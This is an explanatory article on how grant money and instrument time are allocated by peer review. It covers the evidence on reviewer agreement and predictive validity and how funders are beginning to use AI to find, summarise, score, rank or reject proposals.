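# AI Ranking of Research Proposals and Allocation of Experimental Resources

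## How are research money and experimental time shared out, and where does AI come in?

Scientists who need money for a project, or time on an instrument too costly for one laboratory to own, usually have to compete for it. They write a proposal, and the funder or facility asks other experts in the field to judge it, a process called peer review. The proposals that the experts rate highest get the grants or instrument time, until the money or time runs out. In recent years some funders have begun to use AI for parts of this work, including programs that match or classify texts and, lately, large language models like those behind ChatGPT. The tasks they give it range from looking for suitable reviewers to turning applicants down.

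### One grant call, from submission to award

The European Research Council (ERC) spends nearly 3 billion euros a year on basic research. Its Starting Grants give early-career researchers up to 1.5 million euros each over five years. The 2027 call closed on 14 October 2026 with 7,710 proposals, according to The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* (2026). Only 373 of them will win funding, based on figures in Daily Baltic's *ERC starter grant success rate set to fall below 5%* (2026).

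The ERC's staff first check whether the application is complete and the applicant is eligible, without judging the science. Eligibility for this grant depends mainly on the date of the doctorate, which can now be up to ten years ago; previously, it had to be two to seven years ago.

The next stage is triage, an early screening that removes some proposals before full review. At the ERC, each panel covers a group of related disciplines, and its members grade a short version of the proposal and the applicant's CV. Only proposals graded A can go forward, and not all of them do, because in recent rounds a panel could invite at most 44 applicants to the next step. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), at least three reviewers rate each application from 1 (exceptional) to 9 before the committee meets (NINDS, *Scoring and Summary Statements*), and the committee then discusses only the better-rated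 ones. Committees discussed about half of applications until November 2025, when NIH cut the share to about a third because a lapse in government funding had left a backlog. The middle third is now labelled "competitive but not discussed" (NIH, *My Application Was Scored as “Competitive But Not Discussed” During Review*, 2026).

The surviving proposals go to outside reviewers, specialists who read the full proposal and write a report. At UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main British public funder, reviewers judge each application against published criteria and typically do not compare it with competing applications, according to UKRI's *How we make decisions*. A panel of experts then compares the proposals and ranks them for funding, usually with the reviewers' reports in hand. UKRI's panels also see the applicant's reply to the reports. The ERC's panels interview the applicants. According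 to the ERC's *Timeframe Starting Grant 2027 evaluation*, those interviews start at the end of May 2027, more than seven months after the deadline.

The panel finishes by ranking the proposals. The funder pays for them in order from the top until the money runs out, and this cutoff is called the funding line. Proposals just above and just below it may hardly differ, and the ERC regularly gives its top grade to projects it cannot afford to fund. UKRI now prefers to sort applications into three tiers where it can. It gives priority to the top tier, rejects the bottom one, and picks from the middle with whatever budget remains, sometimes by lottery.

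### Beam time and telescope time

Large facilities share out experimental time in much the same way, but on a smaller scale and faster. Beam time is time at a source of intense X-rays or neutrons, which researchers use to look inside proteins, batteries or alloys. To apply for it, a team writes a few pages rather than the dozens that a large grant can take. The team requests a fixed number of shifts, often of eight hours each. Astronomers request hours or nights on a telescope. Many facilities invite proposals once or twice a year. Their staff check that the experiment is safe and technically possible, a panel ranks the requests, and a scheduler assigns the dates.

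Successful teams get hours at a facility, usually without money. Time is awkward to ration because a clear night can't be saved for next year, as a funder's unspent money can. A star may be above the horizon only in certain months, and an instrument may be in place for only some of the weeks, so a lower-ranked request sometimes gets in because it fits a gap. Mistakes do less harm than with a five-year grant, because a rejected team can try again within the year and the facility soon knows whether an accepted one got its measurement.

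### How much of the work can AI take over?

An AI system can do six jobs in this process, listed here from least to most delegated, with the state of each in 2026.

1. Finding reviewers. A program compares the proposal with what possible reviewers have published and suggests names to the staff. This is in use. The Swiss National Science Foundation's matching system is one of the case studies in Newman-Griffis, Woods and colleagues (2025), in *Funding by Algorithm*, a handbook that grew out of two years' work with 13 funders.
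2. Summarising. A language model condenses a proposal, or merges several reviewers' reports into one. KMi's *SKM nets UKRI grant to put AI in the grant-review driving seat* describes a 12-month trial of this and other roles at a British research institute. UKRI's own reviewers may not do it: under UKRI's *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment* they may polish the wording of a report with AI but must not feed it any part of the application.
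3. Flagging weak proposals. The AI system marks those that look unlikely to succeed, and a person checks before anyone turns them down. The "la Caixa" Foundation in Spain has used AI to score proposals ahead of review.
4. Acting as one reviewer among several. The AI system's score sits beside those of two or three humans. Researchers are still testing this. Yusuf (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, tried six models on 2,267 British applications and thought the results might justify replacing one human reviewer, though not the panel.
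5. Ranking. The AI system puts the whole field in order and people work from its list. Geraint Rees of University College London and James Wilsdon of the Research on Research Institute (RoRI) have urged funders to let AI prioritise and shortlist, in an article that RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* summarises. UKRI has got as far as planning a retrospective trial on old applications.
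6. Deciding. What the AI system puts out settles the matter. This has happened at least once, in a UKRI-funded cybersecurity call where AI rejected half of the proposals before any human had read them, as Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) revealed. After protests the organisers promised to look at every application again, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).

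An AI reviewer is an AI system that scores, compares or ranks research proposals, however people use its output. An AI allocator is an AI system whose ranking determines who gets money or experimental time, with or without a human sign-off. The same software can be either, depending on how people use it. A tool bought to flag applications becomes an allocator if a programme officer with 600 applications and only a week to process them accepts every flag without checking it. Funders don't necessarily move up the scale one step at a time. The cybersecurity call went straight to the top while AI as an ordinary extra reviewer was still being tested.

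### Comparing two rankings

Most studies of AI reviewers measure how closely the AI's ranking of proposals matches the experts' ranking. The usual measure is rank correlation, which ranges from −1 when the two rankings are in opposite order to 1 when they are identical.

| Proposal | Panel's rank | AI reviewer's rank | Difference | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
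| C | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4. Spearman's rho, the most common form of rank correlation, is 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)), where S is that sum and n is the number of proposals. The formula assumes no ties. Here rho is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Identical rankings give 1, exactly reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give values near 0.

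Despite a rho of 0.8, the panel and the AI reviewer would choose different winners if the funder could afford only one grant. If it could afford two, both would choose A and B. If a second AI reviewer ranks the proposals B, D, A, E, C, the squared differences add up to 14 and rho falls to 0.3. With two grants to give, this reviewer would fund B and D, and A, the panel's favourite, would get nothing. Real values can be this low. The best model in Yusuf's test had a mean rho of 0.26 with the reviewers' average scores. Five proposals are also far too few to prove anything, because eight of the 120 possible orders score 0.8 or better against the panel's, so a random order would do as well about one time in fifteen.

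Agreement with a panel is only as useful as the panel's judgement is good, which can be assessed by reliability and predictive validity. Reliability is how closely other reviewers of the same kind would reproduce a proposal's score. Predictive validity is how well scores given before the research forecast its results. If a panel does badly on both, an AI reviewer that closely matches it could do badly too.

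### Why funders are looking at AI now

Applications are growing much faster than budgets. Rees and Wilsdon found that applications to 12 funders in six countries were 17% above their 2022 level in 2024 and 57% above it in 2025, which implies a rise of about a third in one year. The increase ranged from 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships. At UKRI, applications have risen by more than 80% in seven years, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*. The ERC's Starting Grant went from 421 awards for 4,807 proposals in one round to 373 awards for 7,710 proposals in the next, which lowers the success rate from 8.8% to just under 5%.

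Rees and Wilsdon suspect that AI has played a large part in the rise in applications, but concede that nobody can yet say how large, according to Times Higher Education's report on their study, *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026). Wider eligibility may also have contributed to the ERC's latest jump, which came just after it let in thousands of people with older doctorates. That cannot be the whole explanation, because applications for its Advanced Grants, which the change did not cover, rose 37% between 2024 and 2026. In *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, Salmon (2026) points to fewer funding opportunities in some areas, which put researchers and universities under more pressure to win the grants that remain.

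AI has made proposals easier to write. Rees said in Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded* that with AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, "the marginal cost of producing an application falls to zero". AI may also be making proposals harder to tell apart. Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding* (2026) describes a study of applications from two large US universities, which found that the more AI help a proposal had, the more its text resembled work that funders had already backed. Rees and Wilsdon found that only 5% of applications fell below the quality threshold in 2025, against 20% in 2018. Some of that improvement may predate ChatGPT, which appeared in late 2022. Whatever the cause, a triage stage that removes only 5% of applications saves reviewers very little work.

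The number of reviewers does not grow with the number of proposals. The ERC received some 2,900 more proposals in its latest Starting Grant call than in the one before. If each needed three readers, the minimum at NIH, that would be about 8,700 extra assessments. Figures on how many experts decline to review are hard to find, so the evidence of a shortage is mostly delays and shortcuts, such as NIH's cut in discussions. UKRI handles 16,000 applications a year and took a median of 195 days in 2025–26 to process those where researchers proposed the topic; it wants to cut that to 90, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions* (2026). Its plan includes limiting applications, having its own staff reject some, and having applicants do more of the reviewing. AI so far has a minor part in the plan.

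*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, surveyed 637 scientists, who estimated that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. Most of that time went back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and some 44% said their main bottleneck had moved downstream over the past two years, towards stages such as physical experiments and data collection. The survey recorded scientists' impressions and did not count hypotheses. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, notes that the scientists came from online panels, where frequent AI users may be over-represented.

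The direction is still plausible. Codreanu told Hall that a computer can check a mathematical proof against formal rules, but testing a predicted protein function requires making the protein and trying it in a living system. Robots do not yet remove this constraint. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who builds virtual laboratories run by AI, says that automated physical laboratories are mostly limited to some chemistry, that work with animals is much harder, and that the equipment can be prohibitively expensive. So a laboratory with more hypotheses than it can test has to rank them, much as a funder ranks proposals, and AI now supplies many of the hypotheses.

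## How far do expert reviewers agree about the same proposal?

In an experiment published in 1981, Cole and colleagues had a second set of experts review 150 real applications to the US National Science Foundation. The second reviews would have reversed about a quarter of the decisions, whereas chance would have reversed half. *Are peer-reviews of grant proposals reliable?* (Jerrim and de Vries, 2020) recounts the experiment and lists later studies from Canada, Australia, Austria and Switzerland that also found low agreement.

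### A replica of an NIH review

In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) found that two reviewers of the same application gave scores no more alike than two reviewers of different applications. Written critiques of the same application did not agree either. They had 43 scientists review 25 real applications for cancer research, with two to four ratings for each, and copied NIH's process as closely as they could, including its instructions and its scale from 1 (best) to 9.

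The researchers also counted the strengths and weaknesses each reviewer listed. Pier explained in Hamilton (2018), *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, that each reviewer was consistent in turning a number of weaknesses into a score, but that reviewers differed from one another in how they did it. One reviewer might give a proposal with five weaknesses a 3, while another might give it a 5. So part of the disagreement may have been about how to use the scale rather than the science.

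### What if all the proposals are good?

Other writers have cited this result as proof that grant review is completely arbitrary. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, object that it can't show that. The reliability of a single review is

r = V / (V + E)

where V is the variance in quality between proposals and E is the variance between reviewers' scores for the same proposal. If researchers study only strong proposals, V shrinks while E stays about the same, so r heads towards zero. The reviewers may be as good as ever at telling strong proposals from weak ones. In the same way, someone who can easily tell tall people from short ones by eye would do badly at ordering a group who were all between 180 and 182 cm.

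Erosheva and colleagues checked this on real scores. They found that r was 0.34 in a sample of 2,076 NIH applications covering the whole range of quality, and 0.37 in 72 applications reviewed for another biomedical programme. When they kept only about the top 70% of applications, the estimate dropped to about zero in both sets. They add that with so few reviewers per proposal, the usual statistical method can give an estimate of exactly zero when the true value is higher. The 95% confidence interval around Pier's zero had an upper limit of 0.14.

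The objection is sound, but this demonstration probably exaggerates it. Erosheva and colleagues selected the best proposals using the same scores whose agreement they then measured, which shrinks the differences between proposals more than selecting by other reviewers' scores would. A rough calculation avoids this problem. If quality follows a bell curve with a variance of 1 and E is 2, then r is 0.33, close to the full-range NIH figure. Among the best 18% of proposals, which is roughly where Erosheva and colleagues place Pier's sample, the variance in quality is only about 0.21, and r falls to 0.21/2.21, or 0.09, which is too small to distinguish from zero with Pier's data.

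The 18% band may be too narrow. *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2017), an earlier paper from the same project, reports that nine of the 25 applications were first versions that NIH had turned down and funded only after revision.

### Wider ranges and more reviewers

Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01 grant proposals?*, had much better data for testing the objection. They used an experiment in which 412 scientists each reviewed three of 48 NIH proposals, giving each proposal about 26 reviews. NIH had funded half of the proposals at the first attempt, with an average score of 1.9. The other half were first versions that NIH had rejected, and those it had scored averaged 3.9. Despite this difference, the average of three reviewers' scores for overall impact had a reliability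 of only 0.2.

That figure is for three reviewers together, and it is easy to confuse with figures for one. The Spearman–Brown formula converts between them. If a single review has reliability r, the average of k independent reviews has reliability

k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

A reliability of 0.2 for three reviewers implies a reliability of about 0.08 for one. Reaching 0.5 would then take 12 reviewers, the same number that Forscher and colleagues report.

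Agreement was therefore above zero but well below the 0.34 for NIH's full range. The objection may explain part of the gap, because this sample also had few weak proposals. All 48 eventually won funding in some form, and only four had gone undiscussed at NIH, where about half of applications used to go undiscussed. The experimenters had also replaced the applicants' names with invented ones. NIH reviewers know who the applicant is, and some of their agreement may come from a shared view of that person.

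Jerrim and de Vries analysed 15,047 reviews of 4,144 proposals to the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), the largest funder of social science in the UK. Reviewers graded the proposals from 1 (poor) to 6 (outstanding), and the correlation between two reviewers of the same proposal was about 0.2. The agreement figures from recent UKRI calls, 0.24 and 0.38, are somewhat higher. The ESRC analysis leaves out some 2,500 proposals that had no review scores. If staff had rejected many of those as weak, the remaining proposals would vary a little less in quality than the full set, but they would still be far closer to a funder's ordinary workload than 25 or 48 hand-picked applications.

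The largest study so far, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), also found low reliability. It collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and put the reliability of a single review at between 0.18 and 0.29. The funder with the lowest reliability, the Foundation Dam, also had the smallest disagreements, an average of 0.54 points on a seven-point scale. Its scores were so close together that even small disagreements were enough to change the order of the proposals. A funder's reviewers can therefore score nearly always within a point of each other and still produce an unreliable ranking.

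### How many reviewers would be enough?

If two reviewers' scores have a correlation of 0.2, as at the ESRC, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average score as 3 × 0.2 / (1 + 2 × 0.2) = 0.43 for three reviewers and 10 × 0.2 / (1 + 9 × 0.2) = 0.71 for ten. The table shows the formula's results for three of the studies.

| Study | One reviewer | Three | Five | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
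| Forscher and colleagues, 48 selected NIH proposals | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Jerrim and de Vries, ESRC | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Erosheva and colleagues, full range at NIH | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.84 |

Whether such numbers are good enough depends partly on convention. Erosheva and colleagues call 0.61 good, following a rule of thumb from psychological testing. Hesselberg and colleagues call only values of 0.75 and above good. They calculate that the Norwegian funders, which use between three and five reviewers per application on average, would need between eight and 14 to reach that level.

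Each extra reviewer adds less than the one before, and reviewers are scarce. The ESRC typically uses three, according to its *Peer review process*. UKRI receives 16,000 applications a year, so going from three reviewers each to ten would require 112,000 more reviews annually. An AI reviewer is appealing largely because it can read every proposal at little extra cost. But the formula assumes that reviewers' errors are independent. Ten runs of one language model don't meet that assumption, because any blind spot in the model is likely to affect all of them.

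The same arithmetic limits how closely any AI reviewer can match human scores. Suppose again that two reviewers correlate at 0.2 and that a funder averages three of them. A fourth human reviewer would correlate at only about 0.29 with that average. An AI reviewer that knew the exact quality of every proposal would reach only about 0.65, because the average is so noisy. A low correlation with human scores therefore doesn't show that an AI reviewer is worse than a person.

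### Near the funding line

At the Research Council of Norway, the largest of the four funders, review scores have a standard deviation of 1.08 points and a single review has a reliability of 0.23. If three people review each proposal, two proposals of equal quality will differ by about 0.6 points on average, slightly more than the standard deviation in quality between proposals (about 0.5). A funder that accepts a proposal averaging 5.7 and rejects one averaging 5.4 is therefore choosing between them mostly by chance.

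Disagreement between reviewers has a large effect on which proposals win. Suppose scores are normally distributed, any two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.2, each proposal gets three reviewers, and one proposal in five is funded. If three new reviewers judged the same proposals, only about 40% of the winners would win again, compared with 20% in a lottery. With ten reviewers, the share rises to a little under 60%. If the funder can afford only one proposal in 20, roughly the success rate expected in the ERC's 2027 Starting Grant call, only about a fifth of the winners chosen by three reviewers would win again with three new ones. These figures assume that funding depends only on reviewers' average scores, without a later panel decision.

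Reviewers agree more about whether to fund weaker proposals than stronger ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* compared pairs of reviewers using a hypothetical funding threshold. The pairs agreed on whether a proposal was fundable for 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top ones. Part of this difference comes from the scale, on which scores from 1.0 to 1.9 were fundable and scores from 2.0 to 5.0 were not, so two reviewers could disagree widely about a weak proposal and both still reject it. That level of agreement is good enough for triage, which only decides whether to reject a proposal. An AI reviewer could therefore match people well at triage and still be of little help in choosing among the best proposals.

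Heyard, Ott and colleagues, in *A Bayesian Approach to Reduce Bias in the Ranking of Peer-Reviewed Grant Proposals*, likewise describe agreement as low, particularly near the funding line. They developed a ranking method for the Swiss National Science Foundation that takes the uncertainty into account. More precise scores are not a realistic alternative, since Kaplan and colleagues estimated in 2008 that scoring proposals as finely as funders' scales require would take hundreds or even thousands of reviewers per proposal.

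At the ESRC, a single negative review was associated with a fall in the chance of funding from around 55% to around 25%, even when the other reviewers had rated the proposal highly. Applicants could nominate some of their reviewers, who almost always gave high scores that were almost unrelated to independent reviewers' assessments. Panels still gave weight to these scores, and a positive review from a nominated reviewer was strongly linked to getting the grant.

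### Does panel discussion help?

Panel discussion did not make reviewers' scores more reliable in a 2012 experiment at the Academy of Finland. To test whether discussion corrects individual reviewers' errors, Fogelholm and colleagues randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels, which assessed the same 65 health research applications.

In a 2017 study, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues put 42 reviewers into four mock NIH panels and gave them the same pool of 25 applications. After discussion, reviewers agreed more with members of their own panel but less with those of other panels. The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Alpha rose from 0.09 to 0.67 within panels and fell from 0.23 to −0.05 between them.

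The scores from before the meetings fit the Spearman–Brown formula. Agreement between single reviewers was 0.08, from which the formula gives 0.22 for averages of three, close to the observed 0.23. After an hour's meeting, reviewers are no longer independent, and averaging their scores does not cancel their errors in the same way. NIH's rules increase agreement further, because panel members who have not read an application in depth are expected to score it within the range that its assigned reviewers announce.

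One application, which the researchers called Molloy, started with an average score of 3.0 (lower is better) in two panels. In one panel, the three assigned reviewers had all settled on a 4 when the chair remarked that this was a very good score for a proposal with such serious problems. All three changed their scores to 5. That panel's final score was 50 on a scale from 10 (best) to 90, and the other panel's was 30. A third panel never discussed Molloy because its reviewers' first scores were too poor.

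The result depended on who the chair was, which is a problem even though this chair may well have been right about Molloy. In a survey of grant reviewers reported by the American Institute of Biological Sciences (AIBS), 32% did not think the chair of their most recent panel had done the job effectively.

This experiment was small, with only 12 applications discussed by two or more panels. The average gap between panels' scores widened from 0.7 to 1.3 points, but the change narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The panels also discussed only the better half of an already good pool, and this restricted range will have lowered the agreement between them. The two experiments undermine the common argument that low agreement among individual reviewers doesn't matter because the panel will resolve it, but they don't establish that discussion makes decisions worse.

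*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* (Pina, Hren and Marušić, 2015) found high agreement among reviewers of EU fellowships and training grants, both before and after their consensus meetings. Pina and colleagues suggest that this may partly reflect the high quality of the proposals. When scores are high and close together, the ranking can still be unreliable, as at the Foundation Dam.

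Hesselberg and colleagues warn that agreement after a discussion may come from groupthink or deference to a senior member. Funders could test this directly by giving the same applications to several independent panels, but they rarely do because of the expense. Discussion could still help in ways these measures of agreement might miss, such as by catching a factual mistake in a review.

### Noise or a real difference of opinion?

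Reviewers can disagree and both be right. A statistician and a clinician may score the same trial proposal differently because one sees a weak analysis and the other an urgent medical need. A funder that picked only reviewers who thought alike would lose one of those views.

Noise is unjustified variation in reviewers' scores. Hesselberg and colleagues divide it into three types, following Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book *Noise*. Level noise arises because some reviewers are generally harsher than others, pattern noise because some are harsh only on certain kinds of proposal, and occasion noise because the same person might score the same proposal differently on another day.

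Level noise, the variation in how strict reviewers usually are, is the easiest to remove because a funder can adjust each reviewer's scores for it. In the Norwegian data, this would have reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%. That is some evidence against the idea from Pier's experiment that reviewers differ mainly in how they translate weaknesses into numbers, at least if each reviewer is uniformly strict or lenient in doing so. Small biases can still change the outcome for proposals near the funding cutoff. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* cites a statistical model of 18,959 NIH applications in which reviewer bias influenced up to a quarter of funding decisions.

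Most of the Norwegian disagreement came from how particular reviewers responded to particular applications, and the scores alone are not enough to tell how much of that was noise and how much was honest difference of opinion. Specialists chosen for their knowledge of the topic disagreed about 15% more than general panel members, although Hesselberg and colleagues had predicted that they would agree more. Specialists may notice problems on which informed people differ, but they may also have been given the harder applications. Reviewers who had to assess an application in depth disagreed about 6% less than ordinary panel members, which suggests that some of the noise comes from hurried reading.

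A funder should respond differently to noise and to real differences of opinion. More reviewers and clearer criteria are sensible remedies for noise. When reviewers hold different opinions, an average can hide the most useful information. On the Norwegian scale, scores of 7, 7 and 1 have the same mean as three 5s, but the first proposal may be a bold idea with one determined opponent and the second competent routine work. An AI reviewer that learns to predict average scores would treat the two alike.

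Reviewers can also agree closely because they use the same shortcut. In the 412-scientist study, reviewers agreed most about the quality of the investigator, and Forscher and colleagues suspect that the reviewers were counting publications and past grants. A program that ranked proposals by the applicant's number of publications would give the same ranking every time, whether or not it identified the best research.

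## Do reviewers' scores predict which research succeeds?

Li and Agha (2015) found in *Big names or big ideas* that NIH grants with better review scores produced more papers, citations and patents. A year later, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall reanalysed most of the same grants in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* and concluded that the scores were of little use for choosing among good applications. Science in the Classroom reprints Li and Agha's paper with notes in *Does peer review choose the best science?*

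### Two studies of the same grants

Li and Agha studied 137,215 R01 grants, NIH's standard research project award, from 1980 to 2008. Each grant had a percentile score from 0 (best) to 100, which ranked its application against the others the same committee had reviewed that year. They counted the papers that acknowledged each grant within five years, the citations those papers had received by 2013, and the patents that cited the grant or its papers.

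Famous scientists tend to get good scores and also attract many citations, so scores could predict citations even if reviewers read only the applicants' CVs. To check for this, Li and Agha compared grants whose holders were increasingly similar. The table shows how much less a grant produced, on average, when its score was one standard deviation (about 10 percentile points) worse.

| Grants compared | Papers | Citations |
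|---|---|---|
| All grants | −14.6% | −18.6% |
| Same committee and year | −8.8% | −19.6% |
| Also similar publication records | −7.4% | −15.2% |
| Also similar careers, past grants, institutions and demographics | −7.3% | −14.8% |

Most of the citation gap remained after accounting for applicants' CVs, which suggests that reviewers learned something more from the proposals. The gap was wider for the biggest successes. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 22% fewer papers in the most-cited 0.1% of their year and 14% fewer patents.

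Fang and colleagues objected that many of these grants had scores that would no longer win funding. NIH seldom funds applications beyond the 20th percentile, and some of its institutes have stopped at around the 10th. So Fang's team analysed only the 102,740 grants with a score of 20 or better, and found that the score explained about 1% of the variation in productivity. Grants scoring 2 or better drew significantly more citations than the rest, but from 3 onwards, grants with neighbouring scores did not differ significantly. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% produced no citations.

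They also calculated the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a grant with above-median citations had a better score than one with below-median citations. The scores had an AUC of 0.54, where a coin toss would give 0.5 and a perfect predictor 1.

### How can both be right?

The two studies address different questions. In Fang's sample, each percentile point worse was associated with about 10 fewer citations, so grants ten points apart differed by nearly 100 on average. That difference is large relative to the median of 116 citations per grant in the full data, but small relative to the variation between individual grants, which had a standard deviation of 574. An agency that funds thousands of grants by score can therefore expect more citations than one that picks at random, but a panel choosing between two good applications will do little better than chance.

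The wider range of scores in Li and Agha's sample may matter less than Fang and colleagues suggest. In the full sample, a score one standard deviation worse went with 18.6% fewer citations. The mean was 291 citations, so the difference is about 54, or 9% of the standard deviation in citations. Squaring 0.09 suggests that scores explained roughly 1% of the variation in citations, hardly more than in the restricted sample.

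Li and Agha estimated that grants scoring near 0 produced 0.05 more papers in the top 0.1% than grants scoring near 10, enough to double the average number per grant. Between scores of 20 and 30, the difference was only 0.0004. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* combines this study with the one by Fang and colleagues and infers that panels can identify the top 2% and the underperformers, with essentially no signal between 2% and 20%. "No signal" is probably too strong, because Fang and colleagues' test would usually have missed a steady decline of 10 citations per point. They had about 4,900 grants at each score, so the standard error of the difference between two neighbouring scores was around 12 citations.

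Some of the link between scores and output may not reflect reviewers' insight. Fang and colleagues note that NIH often cuts the budgets of grants it funds despite a poor score, which could make them less productive. *Alternative models* suggests that the top 2% may owe some of their success to the Matthew effect, in which scientists get more credit because they are already established. Li and Agha control for publications and career stage, but these can't capture everything that makes a scientist well known.

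*Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) reviews several smaller studies, which don't settle whether reviewers' scores predict success. Among 6,873 grants from NIH's heart institute, scores had an AUC of 0.52 for predicting which would produce a paper in the most-cited tenth. Across 227 projects at a biological-sciences funder, scores correlated moderately with later citations. Stimulus money also allowed the heart institute to fund 165 grants that it would normally have rejected. Their citation impact per dollar did not clearly differ from that of 458 grants that had met the funding line, but this doesn't show that the two groups were equally good.

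### Can reviewers at least recognise weak proposals?

*Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (Boudreau, 2026) reviewed 52 experiments and concluded that peer review is better at filtering out poor submissions than at ranking good ones. In one experiment, a medical journal sent reviewers a paper with deliberate errors. On average, the reviewers pointed out fewer than half of the errors, but only 15 of the 203 reviews recommended acceptance.

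That was a finished paper, which is easier to judge than a plan. Much of the other evidence for the filter shows only that reviewers agree about which submissions are weak, and they could all be wrong. The NIH data can't show whether they are right because the weakest applications rarely won grants, so nobody saw what they would have produced. This problem is known as selective labels. Among the grants NIH funded, Li and Agha found no sign that those with better scores were less likely to produce little-cited papers.

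Wang partly avoided the problem by studying 10,625 papers that a leading machine-learning conference rejected between 2017 and 2024. The conference publishes reviewers' scores even for rejected papers, many of which later appear elsewhere and are cited. Wang ranked the rejected papers by average score and selected enough from the top to have increased the conference's acceptances by 1%. Two years later, the selected papers ranked 10.7 citation percentiles higher than a lottery among all the rejected papers would have achieved. With enough papers to increase acceptances by 10%, the advantage was 6.6 percentiles. Average scores therefore help predict citations among rejected papers, at least for finished papers in one field. Wang could trace citations for only about 70% of the rejections.

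How well scores predict success also depends on the reviewer. Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024), in *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions*, examined 16,636 evaluations of 5,769 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder in Denmark. They gauged how well reviewers knew a topic by using language models to compare each proposal with the reviewer's publications. Overall, scores were weak predictors of papers, citations and wider attention, but scores from reviewers who knew the topic well were strong predictors. Reviewers who had published in *Science* or *Nature* had more influence on the decision but did not predict outcomes better.

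The topic experts were accurate when they gave poor scores but made large errors when they gave the best ones, apparently because they overrated some proposals in their own area. Franzoni and colleagues used reviewers' workloads to correct statistically for the missing results of rejected proposals, assuming that workload could affect a funding decision but not the research that followed. They could not fully rule out that experts had received proposals on mainstream topics, whose results are easier to predict. A trial registered by a researcher at the same university, *Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance*, would remove that doubt by matching reviewers and proposals at random.

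### What do papers and citations miss?

A trial may show convincingly that a promising drug doesn't work. That result could spare patients a useless treatment and other laboratories years of effort, yet the paper may get few citations or never be published. A funder that judged its reviewers by citation counts would treat funding that trial as a mistake.

The value of other results takes a long time to become clear. NBER's *Bias against Novelty in Science* (2016) reports that short citation windows can miss the value of novel work. Li and Agha stopped counting citations in 2013, five years after the last grants they studied began, and they expected many more patents to follow. An AI reviewer trained to predict two-year citations could learn to give higher scores to already fashionable topics.

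A few very large successes also dominate the totals. In Li and Agha's data, the mean number of citations per grant was two and a half times the median. A review system that found one extra breakthrough among hundreds of ordinary projects might be well worth having, but its AUC would hardly change, because AUC ignores how far above the median a grant scores.

A grant pays for staff and equipment, so funded applicants may publish more than rejected ones even if the panel chose them at random. Estimates of this effect vary widely. In German psychology, *Human capital, gender, institutional environment and research funding* found that grants raised publications 44% above what a researcher's record would predict. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* found that a British award had no significant effect on papers or citations, but a large one on later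 research income. Because winning one grant helps a researcher win the next, later grants are a poor measure of whether the panel chose well.

### Do panels mark down novel or risky work?

For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran a real grant competition at a US medical school and randomly assigned reviewers to proposals. Each of the 142 reviewers scored 15 of the 150 proposals without knowing who had written them. A proposal counted as novel if it combined medical keywords that had never appeared together in the PubMed database. After statistical controls, the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points lower than the least novel on a 10-point scale. The penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth of proposals, and among the less novel ones a little more novelty raised the score.

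This estimate is less certain than the experimental design suggests. Boudreau and colleagues could randomise the reviewers but not the novelty of the proposals. Their controls were available for only 689 of the 2,130 reviews, or roughly 50 proposals. Without any controls, the penalty was 0.25 points, too small to distinguish from zero. They also acknowledge that the most novel ideas may have been less likely to work.

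*Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) followed 103,164 cycles of NIH funding and recorded whether each grant was renewed, as about 45% were. It measured risk in four ways, using papers from the cycle that was ending, and compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest.

| Measure of risk | Difference in renewal rate, percentage points |
|---|---|
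| Wide gap between the most and least cited papers | −9.5 |
| Later work cites the paper but not the sources it built on | −11.1 |
| Topics new to the investigator | −6.9 |
| Topics that peers were not studying | −4.0 |

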